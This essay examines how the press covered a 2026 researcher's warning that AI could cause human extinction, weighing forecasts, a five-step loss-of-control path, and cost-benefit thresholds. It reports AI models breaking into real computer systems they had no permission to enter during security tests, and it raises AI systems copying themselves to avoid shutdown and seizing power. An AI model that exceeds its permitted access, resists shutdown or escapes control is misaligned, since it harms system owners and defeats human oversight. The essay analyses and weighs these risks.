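Hubinger's reply strongly supports the first two rows but gives little support to the last. If ten colleagues confirm that they are all afraid, that shows Coxon described them correctly. Axios also reported a claim by Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable AI, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". An anonymous staff survey could check that. But even if Marks is right, the reason may be that senior people know more, or that a company founded on fear of AI promotes people who share the fear.

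### From a clever machine to extinction

Coxon's thread contains little about how AI would kill anyone, and reporters were right to look for an explanation. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described two broad paths: people could use powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Later that month, Geoffrey Hinton explained one version of the second path. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he said that AI systems mainly care about achieving "whatever goal you give them", and that such a system might derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people. For example, an AI told to keep a power station running might treat the engineers who can switch it off as an obstacle.

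The path through loss of control needs at least five things to happen, all within ten years if Hubinger's forecast is to come true:

1. Developers build an AI far more capable than people.
2. They fail to make it pursue the goals they intend.
3. It adopts a goal that people stand in the way of.
4. It gains so much power that nobody can stop it.
5. It kills everyone.

Suppose someone gives these steps chances of 60%, 60%, 70%, 70% and 60%, assuming each time that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplied together, they come to about 11%. A critic accepts the first four figures but gives the last step 5%, reasoning that killing everyone on earth is much harder than defeating humanity, and so gets 0.9%. The two agree on the first four steps, and therefore on an 18% chance that AI escapes human control for good, but a reporter who gave only their final numbers would make them sound like members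 of opposing camps.

*When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) warns that multiplying guesses like this can mislead, because the steps may be linked. Someone who pictures today's software might give the fourth step only 20% instead of 70%, which would cut the total from 11% to 3%. But they would be picturing the wrong machine, because the fourth step matters only if the first has happened, and a machine far more capable than people would find it much easier to gain power than today's software would.

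Marcus objects mainly to the last step of the argument. He doesn't think machines are trying to take over now or will be soon, and he says superintelligence doesn't exist yet, though it presumably will. But he argues that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would need a way to annihilate the entire species. He says that he has never seen anyone who predicts doom treat this problem with sophistication, and that these people know nothing about how wars work. Coxon hadn't spelled out his argument, so Marcus assumed it resembled the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and criticised that. He admitted he was guessing, but Coxon may have had a different argument in mind.

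Another critic, Benthall (2026), wanted more precision about the first step. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, he calculates risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability. If a house by a river has a 2% chance of flooding each year (the hazard), is worth $300,000 (the exposure), and would lose half its value in a flood (the vulnerability), the expected loss is $3,000 a year. With extinction, everybody is exposed, but Benthall objects that "AI" is too vague to be the hazard. He also asks, reasonably, what Marks meant by outcomes "similarly bad" to human extinction.

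### Two clocks and several kinds of doom

Coxon gave a date but no probability. "Could kill us all by the end of the decade" fits a 50% chance as well as a one-in-a-thousand chance. Hubinger gave both a probability and a period, but his period was the next ten years, ending in 2036, while Coxon's ends in about four years.

It is easy to confuse the next ten years with this decade, which has about four years left, and paddo's summary did so when it reported Hubinger's figure as "over 10% this decade". A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be about 4% over the first four. The summary therefore more than doubled the near-term danger, unless Hubinger thinks most of the danger comes early, which he didn't say.

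The forecasts also describe different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put Hubinger's estimate beside Hinton's 10% to 20% chance of extinction and Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". A very bad outcome may leave most people alive, so Amodei's higher number doesn't make him more pessimistic than Hinton. Axios also quoted a conditional forecast from Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, in which case "most people could die", which is not the same as extinction.

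### Who disagrees, and what would persuade them

Hubinger's estimate is high even among people who study the subject. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median answer, assuming rapid AI progress, was 10%. Hubinger gave a far worse event more than a 10% chance of happening within ten years. He may know things the panel didn't, but readers should hear that many informed people put the danger much lower.

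Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo compares the numbers to late-night talk in a student dormitory, because nobody has a framework for working them out. He also thinks that critics who dismiss every warning as a scare tactic are giving in too easily to their own assumptions. His complaint about the numbers is reasonable, because Hubinger didn't show how he got his. But a forecaster who writes down the steps and a percentage for each has at least a crude framework, and critics can then dispute particular steps or percentages.

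Amodei disagreed with Coxon about the remedy. According to paddo, he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", but he had just written in an essay that pacing AI development did not mean halting it. A headline saying that Anthropic's chief executive agreed with the man who had just resigned in protest would be correct but would leave out their main disagreement.

In the parts of his posts that the press quoted, Coxon doesn't say what would change his mind. Hubinger says he is worried because Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence and because AI is improving itself faster than he and his colleagues expected, so a convincing plan or a marked slowdown ought to lower his estimate. A reporter could have asked him by how much.

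The critics should answer the same question. Marcus could say which demonstration would persuade him that a machine might carry out the last step, or at least the fourth. Bode calls the danger "documentably false", but nobody can document now that something won't happen by 2030. He could document that today's software isn't sentient, but Coxon didn't claim it was.

### The same questions about a break-in

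That September, Anthropic published a different kind of warning, its assessment of the cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. This assessment does much better on the same questions.

The primary document describes particular events that the owners of the systems could have noticed. The company observed that its models got into computers they had no permission to enter, and it inferred the reason. Its explanation has separate steps, so a critic can accept that a misconfiguration let the models out and that testers had told them they were in a simulation, but dispute that the models wrongly discounted evidence that the systems were real. The critic might argue that a human tester with the same instructions would also have carried on. Logs showing that the models had no evidence that the systems were real would refute the company's explanation.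 The events have already happened, so nobody needs to estimate their probability.

The assessment still has a weakness, because Anthropic was judging its own conduct as well as its models'. Gebru and Bender's complaint about the phrase "rogue model" is relevant here and also applies to reporters' wording. The Associated Press wrote that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had "broken out of testing environments". That suggests the models defeated a barrier, but Anthropic says that in its cases a misconfiguration had left the environments open.

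Forlini thinks another of the summer's break-ins, by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, helped Coxon's warning spread because it gave people a tangible example of AI doing what would be a crime if a person did it. Such break-ins are relevant evidence because they make it more plausible that a capable system will do things its developers didn't intend, and that it can get into places where it doesn't belong. But Davila Montenegro points out that evidence about a cyberattack can't establish the probability of extinction. Of the five steps, the break-ins bear on the second, perhaps a little on the fourth, and hardly at all on the fifth, where Marcus and Hubinger probably differ most.

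### Why a 10% forecast is hard to refute

If everyone is still alive in 2036, that will be very weak evidence that Hubinger was wrong, though his critics will want to say he was.

Hubinger gave survival through the decade a probability of 0.90, while a colleague who put the risk at 1% would have given it 0.99. Survival therefore favours the colleague by a ratio of 1.1. A reader who began by thinking the two were equally likely to be right would now favour the colleague by 52% to 48%. Becoming 95% sure would take 31 such decades in a row, or more than three centuries, even if each decade were a fresh and independent test.

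Extinction would favour Hubinger by ten to one, but the only result anyone can observe is the one that says almost nothing.

Bolder forecasts are easier to refute. Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Because he was certain, a few uneventful months would be enough to prove him wrong. A forecast of 10% is much harder to refute, but it is the honest one to give if the evidence supports it.

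Counting the researchers who agree doesn't help either. If a hundred researchers each give a 10% chance of human extinction, they are all forecasting the same event, so we would learn no more from the outcome about the accuracy of that estimate than if only one of them had made it.

A better way is to ask about earlier events on which the two sides disagree. Axios reports that researchers worry, among other things, about an AI copying itself or resisting shutdown. Say a worried forecaster gives a 60% chance that some AI system will copy itself onto outside computers to avoid a shutdown by the end of 2028, and a calm one gives it 10%. If it happens, the evidence favours the worried forecaster by six to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the calm one by 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to one, which is as much as we would learn from eight or nine quiet decades. Either result would show who understands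 these systems better, though neither would settle whether AI will kill everyone.

### When a small chance is enough

People act on dangers even when they are unlikely. Most homeowners buy insurance even though they will probably never have a serious fire. Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. Even a crash rate of one in a hundred flights would be intolerable, since an airport with 300 departures a day would lose three planes daily.

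The comparison leaves out what might be lost by being cautious. Stopping AI development may deprive the world of medicines, a more serious loss than the holiday a passenger misses by refusing to board. Boeing's engineers would also have crash records to support their figure, and Hubinger has no such records.

A rough calculation can show how high a risk must be to justify the cost of reducing it. Suppose a government will spend up to $10 million to prevent one expected death, and a programme of safety tests would cost $50 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, the tests are worth the money if the risk is above about one in 160,000. If a pause in AI development would cut the risk by the same amount but cost $10 trillion, the pause would be worth the money only if the risk were above one in 800.

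Hubinger's estimate and the colleague's 1% are both far above the two thresholds, so both people could support the same policies despite the tenfold difference in their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 should want the tests but not the pause. This also partly answers Marshall's objection. It is very hard to say whether the risk is 3% or 8%, but a government may only need to know whether it is above one in 800.

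Critics reply that this kind of reasoning can justify any alarm. The calculation above counted only people now alive, but Benthall notes that it could include everyone who would otherwise live until the sun burns out. If that is a million billion people, the $10 trillion pause becomes worthwhile at a risk of one in 100 million. Someone could claim a chance that high for almost any frightening story, and a government that accepted the argument would have to spend everything it had on preventing the most terrible one.

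The objection is a good one, and it shows that the size of a possible disaster isn't enough to justify acting on a warning. Suppose a man warns that street lighting will provoke an alien invasion. Nobody can prove that the chance is zero. But it is equally possible that street lighting would scare the aliens away, so his warning gives us no reason to switch the lights off. We should make sacrifices in response to a warning only if there is evidence for the danger and some reason to think that our response would reduce it rather than increase it.

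The warning about AI is better supported than the one about street lights, because models have broken into real systems and the head of alignment research at a leading company says the company has no plan for superintelligence. The second condition is less certain. Coxon thinks a temporary ban might help, but he says many people at Anthropic think less responsible developers would get there first if Anthropic stopped. A ban on every developer, rather than on one company, would address that concern, so the details of a proposal matter as much as the percentage.

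### A careful report of the claim

A reporter with an evening to write up Coxon's resignation could have covered most of this in a few hundred words. The article might have begun like this:

> A researcher who spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic has resigned, accusing both companies of racing to build AI that could kill everyone. He published no internal documents. A senior colleague at Anthropic agreed that the danger is real and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. This is his personal estimate, and he did not explain how he reached it. He said the risk from present models is low.

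The headline should keep the word "could" for Coxon, who gave no probability, and the ten years for Hubinger. The article would describe how a loss of control might happen and say that no AI has come close to the later steps. It would report the summer's break-ins as evidence about the earlier steps, including the companies' part in them. It would quote somebody like Marcus on the step he rejects, and give the expert panel's lower estimate, noting that it concerns a different event and date. It would also mention that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and that Coxon, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), had left two months before any of his shares would have vested.

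The reporter would also ask Coxon, Hubinger and Marcus what they expect to see by the end of next year if they are right, and what would surprise them. The newspaper could then print their answers and check them later.
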